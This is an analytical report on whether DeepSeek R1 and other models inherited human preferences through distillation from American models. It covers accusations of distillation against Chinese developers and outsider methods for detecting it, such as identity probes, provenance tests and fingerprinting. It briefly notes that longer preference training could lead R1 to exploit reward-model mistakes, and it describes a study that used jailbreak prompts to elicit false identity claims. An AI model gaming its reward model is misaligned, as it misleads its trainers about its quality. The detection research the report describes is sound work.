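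The other 200,000 or so examples covered subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took many of these from V3's own SFT data. For some tasks it also asked V3 to write out its reasoning before answering, and told it to consider what the user needed, including needs the user hadn't stated. Annotators checked the results for accuracy.

Only the last round of reinforcement learning used reward models for helpfulness and safety. The round lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them could lead R1 to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Those 400 steps may still have had a large effect on R1's manner, since RLHF can change how a chatbot behaves without changing much of what it knows.

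DeepSeek writes that it used these reward models to "capture human preferences", but V3 supplied the labels for helpfulness. DeepSeek built the training data as follows:

1. V3 compared two answers to the same question four times, with the answers in a random order each time.
2. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept the pair only if the scores differed by more than 1.
3. It balanced the dataset so that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

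This produced 66,000 pairs. V3's instructions followed the format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which AI judges compare chatbots. V3 was told to write its own answer first, then consider whether the two answers it was comparing were helpful, relevant and concise. Its verdicts therefore depended partly on criteria that people had written and partly on whatever V3 had learned about what makes an answer good.

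V3 might have picked up the preference of OpenAI's trainers for long answers from ChatGPT's answers on the web. The third step could have blocked this preference, because a reward model is unlikely to learn that longer is better if the preferred answers in its dataset are no longer on average than the rejected ones. Balancing the lengths doesn't remove less visible preferences, such as how much to hedge or when to refuse.

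For safety, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled as safe or unsafe according to its guidelines. It doesn't say whether people or a model applied the labels. They are direct human feedback if people applied them, but if V3 did, they are AI feedback, and the question is then where V3 learned to tell a safe answer from an unsafe one.

R1 is therefore a less certain source of indirect human feedback for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 than Qwen3, which had a reward model trained on human preference data. Human preference labels may have reached R1 only through V3 or the safety labels.

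### Where V3's judgements came from

DeepSeek had already used SFT to train V3 on 1.5 million examples. The reasoning examples drew on an internal version of R1, presumably earlier than the one DeepSeek released. For writing, role-play and simple questions, an older chatbot, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked that they were correct.

Annotators can check a date or a calculation without relying on preference, but a short story has no reference answer, so an annotator who rejects one is likely to be relying partly on taste. DeepSeek doesn't describe what the annotators looked for in such cases. Stanford CRFM gives the company no points on whether it discloses who supplied its human-generated data, what instructions they had or how it paid them.

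For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used automatic checks where it could and a reward model elsewhere. It trained the reward model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each judgement, but it didn't report who or what made the judgements, which is the most important gap in the published account. If DeepSeek's annotators made them, V3 had ordinary direct feedback, and R1 inherited it from another model of the same company. If a GPT model made them, OpenAI's annotators would have influenced R1 through two further models. If an earlier DeepSeek model made them, the source of the feedback depends on how DeepSeek had trained that model.

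DeepSeek also used V3 to judge its own answers to open-ended questions. It followed Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, giving V3 written principles to guide its verdicts, and had V3 vote several times on each answer. To show that V3 was good enough for this, DeepSeek tested it on RewardBench, which measures how well a model picks the better of two answers. V3 scored 87.0%, or 89.6% with six votes, compared with 86.7% for the best version of GPT-4o and 88.7% for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

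These scores suggest that by the end of 2024 DeepSeek had little need to use GPT-4o as a judge. They don't show how V3 learned to agree so well with the benchmark's preferred answers. It could have learned from human reviews or ChatGPT's answers on the web, from DeepSeek's annotators, or from V2.5.

DeepSeek's denials don't settle V2.5's role either. The statement about web data concerns V3-Base, not the models before it. Suppose DeepSeek had fine-tuned V2.5 on chat answers from GPT-4. V2.5 would have carried some of GPT-4's habits into V3's SFT data, and DeepSeek would have passed them to R1 when it reused that data. Li and colleagues' experiment with two generations of copying suggests that such habits can survive the second.

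The table below lists the points at which human preferences could have entered. The middle column shows what DeepSeek has documented, and the right column shows what could follow from it.

| Stage | What DeepSeek reports | Preferences that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base: pretraining | Web pages, some with many answers from OpenAI's models | Those of OpenAI's annotators, in an unknown amount |
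| V3: SFT | V2.5 wrote general answers, which annotators checked | Those of DeepSeek's annotators; any that V2.5 had acquired |
| V3: reinforcement learning | Reward model trained on preference data from an unstated source; V3's own votes | Those of unknown labellers; those in the written principles |
| R1-Zero | Automatic checks of accuracy and format | Almost none beyond those already in V3-Base |
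| R1: first SFT stage | Annotators rewrote reasoning and checked a model's rewrites | Those of DeepSeek's annotators, as edits and not labels |
| R1: first reinforcement learning | Automatic checks; reward for keeping to one language | The researchers' preference for readable answers |
| R1: second SFT stage | R1's filtered reasoning; general examples, many from V3's data | Any that V2.5 and V3 had acquired; those of DeepSeek's annotators |
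| R1: last reinforcement learning | 66,000 pairs judged by V3; 106,000 prompts with safety labels | V3's standards; those of unknown safety labellers |

DeepSeek also evaluated V3 on two benchmarks that use OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On one of them, V3 won 70.0% of its comparisons, up from 50.5% for V2.5. If DeepSeek chose between versions of V3 partly by such scores, it would have favoured versions whose answers GPT-4 Turbo rated highly, even without training on any GPT outputs. DeepSeek doesn't say in its report whether it chose versions this way.

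### Copied reasoning and copied preferences

The public argument has mainly been about whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning ability. Whether it copied human preferences is a separate question, because a model can learn one without much of the other. Training on o1's algebra solutions, once checked for correctness, would teach reasoning but few preferences, while training on GPT-4's choices between pairs of emails would teach preferences but little reasoning.

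The evidence for copied reasoning is weak. V3 solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems and GPT-4o solved 9.3%, so imitating GPT-4o can't explain DeepSeek's results in mathematics. OpenAI's o1 was a strong enough teacher, but OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. Nolan points out that o1's visible answers were also written step by step, which could have helped train a rival. DeepSeek may have used some of those answers, but the replications suggest that it didn't need to.

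If DeepSeek did copy o1's solutions, R1 would be less impressive as an independent achievement, and OpenAI would have good grounds to complain that DeepSeek breached its terms. R1 would also be weaker evidence that a developer with fewer chips can catch up on its own, though the copying would matter much less for questions about human labelling.

There is even less evidence about copied preferences, because the accusers haven't said what kind of outputs they think DeepSeek collected. Seetharaman and Arámburo (2026), in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, describe distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. This would be AI feedback, and it could pass preferences directly to the newer model. But this is the two Reuters reporters' explanation of the term, not evidence that DeepSeek used an OpenAI model as a judge for training.

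The reported volume of data isn't much help either. DeepSeek used V3 to make 264,000 judgements for its 66,000 helpfulness pairs. At Lambert's estimate of less than a cent per judgement, a leading company's model could have made them for under $2,640. A security team might never notice an operation that small, and a very large extraction could consist entirely of computer code.

DeepSeek could have afforded human labels, so it wouldn't have needed to borrow OpenAI's preferences to save money. At $1 to $10 a judgement, paying human annotators to judge each pair once would have cost $66,000 to $660,000. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Human labels would have been a noticeable expense for R1 but a modest one for the whole project.

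If DeepSeek copied preferences from OpenAI's models after pretraining, R1 relied on inherited human feedback, as Zephyr did. R1's success would then not show that a developer can do without annotators, even if all its reasoning were original.

Even if DeepSeek didn't train on OpenAI's outputs, R1 wouldn't be such an example. DeepSeek's own annotators rewrote R1's reasoning and checked V3's general answers, and DeepSeek doesn't say who labelled the preference data for V3 or the safety data for R1. R1-Zero is a much better candidate, because its training after pretraining used no preference labels from people or models. But DeepSeek judged R1-Zero too hard to read and too narrow, and it used annotators and AI judges to make a general assistant.

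## How common is this among other frontier developers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government have between them accused eight Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. In the published accounts, only three of the eight (DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi) are accused of having an American model judge answers, the use that supplies feedback directly. Most of the outputs allegedly used were reasoning, code and records of AI agents at work.

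DeepSeek's denials covered OpenAI's models and the original R1. The 2026 accusations mostly concern Claude and newer Chinese models, so the denials don't apply to them.

### Claude as a judge

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of these. Anthropic says DeepSeek sought reasoning on a range of tasks, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship, and grades for answers marked against rubrics. It says the grading tasks made Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". If this is right, DeepSeek trained on AI feedback from a competitor's model, much as Zephyr's developers did with GPT-4.

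How much of Claude's taste the grades carried depends on the rubrics, and Anthropic hasn't published any.

In the censorship task, Claude supplied the wording, but the preferences about what made a reply acceptable came from DeepSeek and, presumably, from Chinese rules. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic's annotators are unlikely to have asked for that.

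Anthropic's September report adds two cases. It says that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai and the maker of the GLM models, used Claude to judge model outputs, score and filter training data, and clean up reasoning transcripts. Zhipu also had Claude Opus 4.6 grade another American model's answers to capture-the-flag problems, which are hacking exercises that usually involve finding a hidden piece of text. Those grades probably depended far more on correctness than on taste. Xiaomi, the phone maker behind the MiMo models, had Claude judge "the quality of certain answers", but Anthropic doesn't specify which ones.

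Filtering training data can pass on preferences without a reward model. Suppose half of a dataset's answers are friendly and half are plain, and a developer filtering by Claude's scores keeps 60% of the friendly ones and 40% of the plain ones. Friendly answers then make up 60% of the filtered data, and a student model trained on it learns to give them at that rate.

Anthropic publishes no breakdown by use for any of these developers. It comes closest with Zhipu, reporting that most of the over 3 million exchanges it attributes to Zhipu during ten days in June were used to clean up reasoning transcripts, so fewer than half can have been judgements. Over longer periods, Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi, together 2% of the roughly 190 million that the September report attributes to named developers. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February total.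 So unless other developers also used Claude as a judge and Anthropic left it out, judging was a very small part of the traffic.

It could still have mattered a lot, because preference training needs relatively little data. If one in ten of the Zhipu and Xiaomi exchanges was a judgement, that would be 380,000 judgements, more than the number of answers GPT-4 scored for UltraFeedback.

### Reasoning, code and agent transcripts

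Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the volume in the September report. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack". The figure then was 28.8 million exchanges. The September figure was over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day.

Alibaba wanted the reasoning that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 wrote while working on software engineering, low-level code and long agentic tasks. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba turned the transcripts into SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This can't have affected Qwen3-32B, which supplied training data for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, because Alibaba released it before either version of Claude existed.

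Alibaba probably obtained fewer separate examples than the number of exchanges suggests. A coding agent sends a new request at every step, such as reading a file or running a test. If each step counts as one exchange and a typical task takes 50 steps, 151 million exchanges come to about 3 million tasks.

The table shows what Anthropic alleges about each developer. The periods differ, so the volumes aren't directly comparable.

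| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Judging answers | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May–July 2026 | Not alleged | Reasoning, software engineering, agent tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million (February report); over 23 million, May–July 2026 | Not alleged | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million (February report) | Not alleged | Coding, tool use |
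| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 (February report); over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Yes, against rubrics | Reasoning, replies that pass censorship |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | Yes | Cleaning transcripts, writing tasks and solutions |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 | Yes, for certain answers | Conversations and coding sessions for SFT and reinforcement learning |
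| SenseTime | No figure | Not alleged | Transcripts bought from data vendors |

Experiments by Sharma and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest that a developer may have acquired preferences from Claude's answers even if it never asked Claude to judge anything. So what the transcripts are about matters as much as whether Claude was judging.

Besides code, agent transcripts record decisions that annotators could well have rated, such as when to ask the user for permission, how much to explain, and when to give up. Alibaba's models could have picked up some of these habits from Claude along with its programming ability.

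Moonshot's case looks more like Vicuna's. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own Kimi model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Vicuna learned ChatGPT's manner from about 70,000 conversations, so Moonshot's customer requests could contain plenty of material on tone, advice and refusals. However, Anthropic describes Moonshot as extracting reasoning from the saved exchanges, and doesn't say whether it also trained on Claude's everyday replies. DeepSeek forwarded customers' requests too, but it selected people using coding tools, so its collection is probably mostly code.

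The volume attributed to DeepSeek is about 80 times larger in the second report than in the first. DeepSeek may have expanded its operation, or Anthropic may have become better at recognising it. The published figures don't let outsiders distinguish between these explanations.

SenseTime's purchases show that a developer can train on Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. Third-party services had recorded their users' conversations with Claude and sold them. A count based on a provider's own records will miss such buyers unless they reveal themselves in some other way, as SenseTime did by using Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor the training.

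### Accusations from OpenAI and the US government

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024. Anthropic's reports name all of these companies except StepFun. The agencies called distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

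Besides Claude, the companies drew on GPT, Gemini and Grok models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists uses for each company. Most of these uses (coding, mathematics, reasoning and agents) also appear in Anthropic's reports, but two others are more relevant to preferences. The agencies allege that Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 outputs to improve Qwen's customer service, where tone and tact matter, and CyberScoop's list for DeepSeek includes creative writing, where hardly any answer is simply correct. The agencies also list reinforcement learning among Moonshot's aims, which could mean that an American model supplied the rewards, or only that it wrote tasks for Kimi to practise on.

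The advisory's account of DeepSeek has a problem with dates. According to SecureWorld, the agencies state that the campaign provided training data for V3 and R1, and they list Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the targeted models. DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1 before any of these three came out. Its later updates to V3 and R1 could have used some of the newer models' outputs, but only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have contributed to the originals.

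The advisory is also not fully independent of Anthropic. The advisory and Anthropic both describe MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, and the agencies cite industry disclosures to support other points. The agencies may also have their own evidence, but treating the advisory as independent confirmation of every point would overstate the evidence.

OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI had detected a large effort, starting on 1 July, to extract its models' hidden reasoning. On 24 and 25 July it saw up to 16,000 requests of one type from more than 4,000 users, and it later found similar requests from over 15,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*. OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but wasn't sure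 that everyone involved belonged to the same group.

Business Today suggests that Moonshot may have used the outputs to train Kimi K3. But Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the requests peaked, so only requests made before then could have contributed to the released model. OpenAI's complaint is only about reasoning, and nothing in these accounts indicates that Moonshot asked an OpenAI model to choose between answers.

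In October, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, to train an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, the report cited people with direct knowledge, and neither the two developers nor OpenAI had publicly confirmed it. Even if the report is accurate, the outputs could be anything from verified proofs to graded essays.

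### Denials and missing records

China's government rejects the accusations. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander" after the White House alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in an April memo, PC Gamer reported. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. It didn't respond to CyberScoop in July, when the White House accused it of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to Reuters in October.

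No accuser has published server logs, account records or training data that would let an outsider check these claims. Anthropic says it based its February accusations on matching internet addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. It also says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that other companies corroborated its findings in some cases. This evidence makes it fairly likely that people at these developers sent the requests.

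It is harder to show that the developers trained on the replies, because Anthropic can't see the computers where the training happens. Anthropic may have had indirect evidence in some cases. For instance, if SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, the code passed through Anthropic's systems. For other developers, the accusation may rest more on the requests themselves, which were repetitive, narrow and far more numerous than ordinary work would need. Running large benchmarks could produce some of the same patterns, though 3 million exchanges a day would be unusually high for that purpose.

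Toner (2026), a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told a US Senate committee in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies are using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Like nearly everyone in this dispute, she was talking about capabilities, so even if she is right, we know very little about how many human preferences the Chinese models acquired.

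The accusers also have a stake in being believed. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and some people argue that the rapid progress of Chinese models shows these restrictions have failed. In the February report, Anthropic replies that much of the progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, so the restrictions are still justified. Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy publicly thanked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, when he accused Moonshot in July.

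The US government also has policies to defend. SecureWorld describes the September advisory as part of a broader push by the administration. It notes that the agencies infer that Beijing knew about the distillation but present no direct evidence. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill to punish distillation by foreign companies, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. CyberScoop reports that American developers face lawsuits from authors, artists and media companies who say the developers trained on their work without permission.

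The accusers' interests give them a reason to emphasise large totals, and little reason to work out what fraction of the exchanges carried human preferences. Those interests don't make the accusations false. Anthropic reports turning away significant revenue by blocking this traffic, which suggests it believes the accusations.

### Developers outside China

American and European developers have trained on rivals' outputs too. Hugging Face, Ai2 and Microsoft named GPT or Claude models in their published training recipes. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, early research on reasoning models drew on Google's Gemini while it still showed users its reasoning. The article suggests that Google began hiding the reasoning partly because it feared distillation.

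Thinking Machines, an American start-up, reportedly used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, to produce some of its early training data. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on outputs from GPT-4o. If both accounts are correct, and K2.5 kept what K2 had learned, preferences from OpenAI's annotators could have reached an American competitor through Moonshot's models. Thinking Machines would have had no practical way of knowing, since it used an openly available model and never needed to contact OpenAI.

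We can't conclude from the list of accused companies that secret distillation is mainly a Chinese practice. Anthropic finds suspicious accounts partly by looking for signs of unauthorised resale and of users in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. An American competitor with an ordinary business account would show neither sign. If it trained on Claude's outputs without permission, it would breach Anthropic's terms, but a few hundred thousand judgements spread over several months might look like normal use by a large customer.

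### ByteDance's ban

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, reportedly told the company's AI researchers in 2023 not to distil competitors' models, and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, citing The Information). ByteDance isn't among the seven developers in Anthropic's September report or the six in the advisory.

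The account is more believable because it dates from 2023, before the US Treasury Secretary's July 2026 threat of sanctions gave Chinese companies an obvious reason to deny wrongdoing.

Several smaller Chinese developers that Anthropic accused have since overtaken ByteDance's models, according to Stan. This would be expected if distillation helps and ByteDance went without it. But one company's ranking is weak evidence, since it also depends on chips, staff and what the company chooses to work on. Baidu and Tencent don't appear on either list of accused developers, so a fuller comparison would have to cover how they did and whether they had similar rules.

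ByteDance's spending on annotators to replace the missing feedback would be especially useful for judging what DeepSeek and Alibaba gained from distillation. If ByteDance spent much more on annotators than they did, that would suggest their models had been getting human preferences from Claude and GPT that ByteDance had to buy. If it spent about the same, their distillation probably served mainly to improve reasoning and code. ByteDance doesn't appear to have published what it spends on human labelling, so outsiders can't yet make the comparison.

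Even a strictly enforced ban wouldn't block every preference from other developers' models. ByteDance's models could still learn from chatbot answers on web pages, and the ban couldn't undo anything they had picked up before 2023.

### What happens when access is cut

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that new safeguards had reduced the data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90% to 99%. This figure is based on the number of reasoning tokens extracted, which The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic measured the reduction itself, and it can count only the extraction it detects.

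If the figure is roughly right, the change could serve as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that affects some subjects and not others. Developers that had depended on Claude suddenly lost most of its reasoning, which did not affect companies that had never used it. Comparing the two groups could test a prediction from Kratsios, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

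A simple version of the test would compare Alibaba with ByteDance:

effect of losing access = (Alibaba after − Alibaba before) − (ByteDance after − ByteDance before)

Suppose people rate the everyday answers of each company's latest model out of 100. Alibaba's score rises from 60 to 62 after the cut, while ByteDance's rises from 60 to 65. The estimated effect is 2 − 5 = −3 points. Subtracting ByteDance's change removes progress that both companies would have made anyway, for example from better public research. But with only one company on each side, a single good or bad release could produce the same result.

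The developers may also have switched to a different teacher model. People cited in The Information's report said the restrictions on Claude pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI. A company that replaced Claude's reasoning with GPT-6 Astra's would have lost little help overall, so its scores would reflect the difference between two American models more than the effect of training without either.

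Anthropic's figure also covers only reasoning tokens, and a 99% fall in those doesn't imply a 99% fall in judgements. Distillers value Claude's reasoning transcripts most, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, and the company has concentrated on protecting them. A developer that wants Claude to choose the better of two emails needs only a one-word answer, though account bans would disrupt that too. Even 1% of Alibaba's alleged volume would be 1.5 million exchanges in three months, almost six times the number of scores in UltraFeedback.

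For questions about human labelling, hiring may therefore be more informative than test scores. A developer that loses access to Claude can try to replace its reasoning with verifiable rewards, but judgements about tone or helpfulness have to come from people, another company's model or the developer's own model. If Chinese developers began buying many more preference labels after the cut, they had probably been using Claude in place of human annotators.

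If hiring did not rise, that would be harder to interpret. These developers might never have needed Claude's preferences, or they might already have acquired enough of them. Alibaba, for example, can use one version of Qwen to judge the next version's answers, and anything the older version learned from Claude would still affect its judgments after Anthropic had blocked every account.

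## Can outsiders tell whether a model was distilled?

Outsiders can sometimes show that two models are related, but they can't yet show that a developer deliberately trained on another company's outputs, or what its model gained by doing so. The accusations against Chinese developers rest largely on account records that only the American companies can see. Everyone else has to look for traces in the finished model, and most of these have several possible causes.

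### Chatbots that give the wrong name

The simplest test is to ask a chatbot who made it. Lee and colleagues, whose tests led Qwen-Max to introduce itself as Claude, tried this on eight models. They put questions about a model's developer, location and technology inside jailbreak prompts. They then used software to rewrite the prompts over many rounds, keeping the ones that produced contradictions. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies.

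The team scored the replies in three ways. The loose score includes any contradiction of the model's true identity. The strict score includes only claims to be GPT or Claude, or to come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it would miss a model distilled from Gemini. The hard score also excludes replies to prompts that contained identity-related keywords. DeepSeek-V3 had a loose score of 0.34, a strict score of 0.25 and a hard score of 0.07. The fall from 0.25 to 0.07 suggests that the prompts may have led the model to give many of the false names.

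GPT-4o-mini seems to have judged the replies accurately. People who checked samples from four of the models agreed with at least 96% of its strict-positive labels. It is much less clear what can be inferred about a model's training from a false name, as the team's own strict scores for base and instruction-tuned models show.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |
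| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than tuned ones. But Meta made the tuned Llama from the base Llama, so anything the base model had learned from other chatbots' text carried over to the tuned model. The difference is probably just that the tuned model had also learned its own name.

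Text from the web could explain the base models' scores without any deliberate distillation. A base model continues text in the most likely way, and on the web, the sentence "I am an AI language model developed by" very often ends with "OpenAI". A model that has learned this pattern will name OpenAI even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models. Lee and colleagues offer the same explanation for the base Qwen model. This explanation doesn't rule out deliberate distillation, since a developer can also include a teacher model's text in pretraining, as Microsoft did with Phi-4.

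The test can also miss real distillation. Microsoft openly trained Phi-4 on outputs from OpenAI's models, but Phi-4 did not get the highest score. Its answers mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its developer, and the team inferred that Microsoft had curated its data about identity. A developer that distills carefully can therefore pass a test that another developer fails just by collecting web pages carelessly.

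### Answers that resemble GPT-4o's

In a second test, which doesn't rely on models' descriptions of themselves, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and 11 other models the same general questions, maths problems and prompts from ShareGPT. An AI judge compared each model's answer with GPT-4o's for style, logical structure and content, then gave an overall score from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar).

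An earlier version of GPT-4o came closest, with 4.24. Qwen-Max scored 4.17 and DeepSeek-V3 4.10, while Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, scored 3.72 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. Doubao's relatively low score fits ByteDance's reported ban on distillation. However, all the scores are fairly high, presumably because competent answers to the same question are similar.

To validate the measure, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on the data from this evaluation. Its similarity score on the general questions rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three, so copying does raise the score. But the experiment didn't test how high a model can score without copying, which one would need to know to treat a high score as evidence of it.

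Some of the other results suggest the answer is "quite high". On the maths problems, Phi-4 and two Qwen models resembled GPT-4o more than an earlier version of GPT-4o did. Across all the prompts, Phi-4, which is known to have been trained on OpenAI models' outputs, scored 4.05, slightly below DeepSeek-V3. The two tests can also disagree about the same model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored 4.14 for similarity but had never claimed to be GPT or Claude.

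The results for reasoning models are even harder to interpret as a measure of distillation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview on the maths problems, while OpenAI's own later version of o1 scored 4.50. On the same problems, none of R1's documented students scored above 3.79 for similarity to R1. If the score measured distillation, it would be stronger evidence that R1 was distilled from o1-preview than that R1's documented students were distilled from R1.

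The paper's appendix also gives the same scores for two of the three sets of prompts, apparently by mistake, so readers can't recompute the averages.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

The similarity scores lack a baseline for how alike two unrelated models should be. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) supplies one by adding control models. The test is meant to catch companies that fine-tune somebody else's model and claim to have built their own.

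The tester sends the suspect and its possible parent many short prompts that have no obvious continuation, and records how often the two models produce the same next token. The tester makes the same comparison between the suspect and control models, which have similar abilities to the possible parent but aren't ancestors of the suspect. The tester concludes that the suspect descends from the possible parent only if the two match significantly more often than the suspect matches any control.

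Suppose the suspect matches the possible parent on 60% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 50%. The difference, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.60 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 4.5

If the true matching rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 4 times in a million. With 100 prompts, the same gap would give a z of 1.4 and could easily be due to chance.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on over 600 models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. Between 90% and 95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. Anyone who can query the models can run it. But the test is designed to detect a model's parent, not its teacher. It would probably trace Zephyr to its base model, Mistral 7B, without revealing that GPT-4 had chosen the winning answers.

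Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data could cause false alarms, and *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one. EleutherAI had trained two of its Pythia models separately on almost the same text. The two models predicted the same next token 79.8% of the time, while one of them matched a fine-tuned version of itself only 77.1% of the time. The control-model test would have wrongly identified the two separately trained models as related, with odds of about 1 in 100,000 that the result was chance.

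Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so a model from a separate training run would reflect that order only by chance. The tester takes a large sample of the parent's training examples, measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each, and checks whether later examples tend to be more probable.

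The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but the tester can use a very large number of examples to detect them. With n examples and a correlation of ρ, the result lies roughly ρ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is about 1 standard error from zero with 10,000 examples, which could easily be chance, but about 10 standard errors with a million, which is very unlikely to be chance.

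The team tested over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, an earlier series of open models from Ai2. For all but six, the odds of getting a result that strong by chance were at most about 1 in 100 million. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. A Pythia model that researchers often use is documented as trained on text without duplicates, but it showed no sign of that dataset's order. Instead, it matched the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, which all but rules out chance.

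Few people can run this test on a commercial model, because it requires the parent's training data in the order the parent saw it. OpenAI could test a rival's model privately for perhaps $180 in queries, at 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. Outsiders would then have to trust the result or persuade OpenAI to release part of the order. The team suggests this as a compromise, for example releasing only the sequence of Wikipedia articles.

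All the fine-tuned models in the experiment started from the parent's weights. If a student was instead trained only on GPT-4's answers, any trace of GPT-4's training order in it would presumably be very faint. Another version of the test works on text alone. If OpenAI obtained a rival's training data, it could in principle use this version to check whether its own model had generated the data, though the method that takes less computation needs several hundred thousand tokens.

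### Fingerprints planted in a teacher's answers

A teacher's owner can make distillation easier to detect by marking the answers in advance. The method in Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, works as follows:

1. At each step, a secret key and the previous two tokens select half the vocabulary as "green".
2. The teacher slightly favours green tokens as it writes.
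3. A student that trains on these answers picks up some of the same tendency.
4. The owner uses the key to measure how often the suspect chooses green tokens. A model that never saw the marked text should do so about half the time.

If the suspect chooses green tokens at a rate g over n test contexts, the probability of a rate that high by chance is at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 contexts, a rate of 52% gives a bound of about 1 in 3,000. A rate of 51% gives only 1 in 7, so the student has to absorb a noticeable part of the mark.

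Earlier fingerprinting methods favoured all green tokens equally. Xu and colleagues use a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and favour the green tokens that a student is most likely to learn. On a set of school maths problems, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. The method also worked when the student and the stand-in came from different model families.

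A stronger mark makes the teacher's answers worse. In one experiment the team used a setting at which the teacher solved only 52% of the maths problems. The team expects companies to mark only the answers to suspicious requests, but the signal weakens when marked text makes up a smaller share of the student's data. The test requires the key, so only the teacher's owner can run it, but the owner doesn't need access to the student's weights. The owner must also have planted the mark before the student's developer collected the answers.

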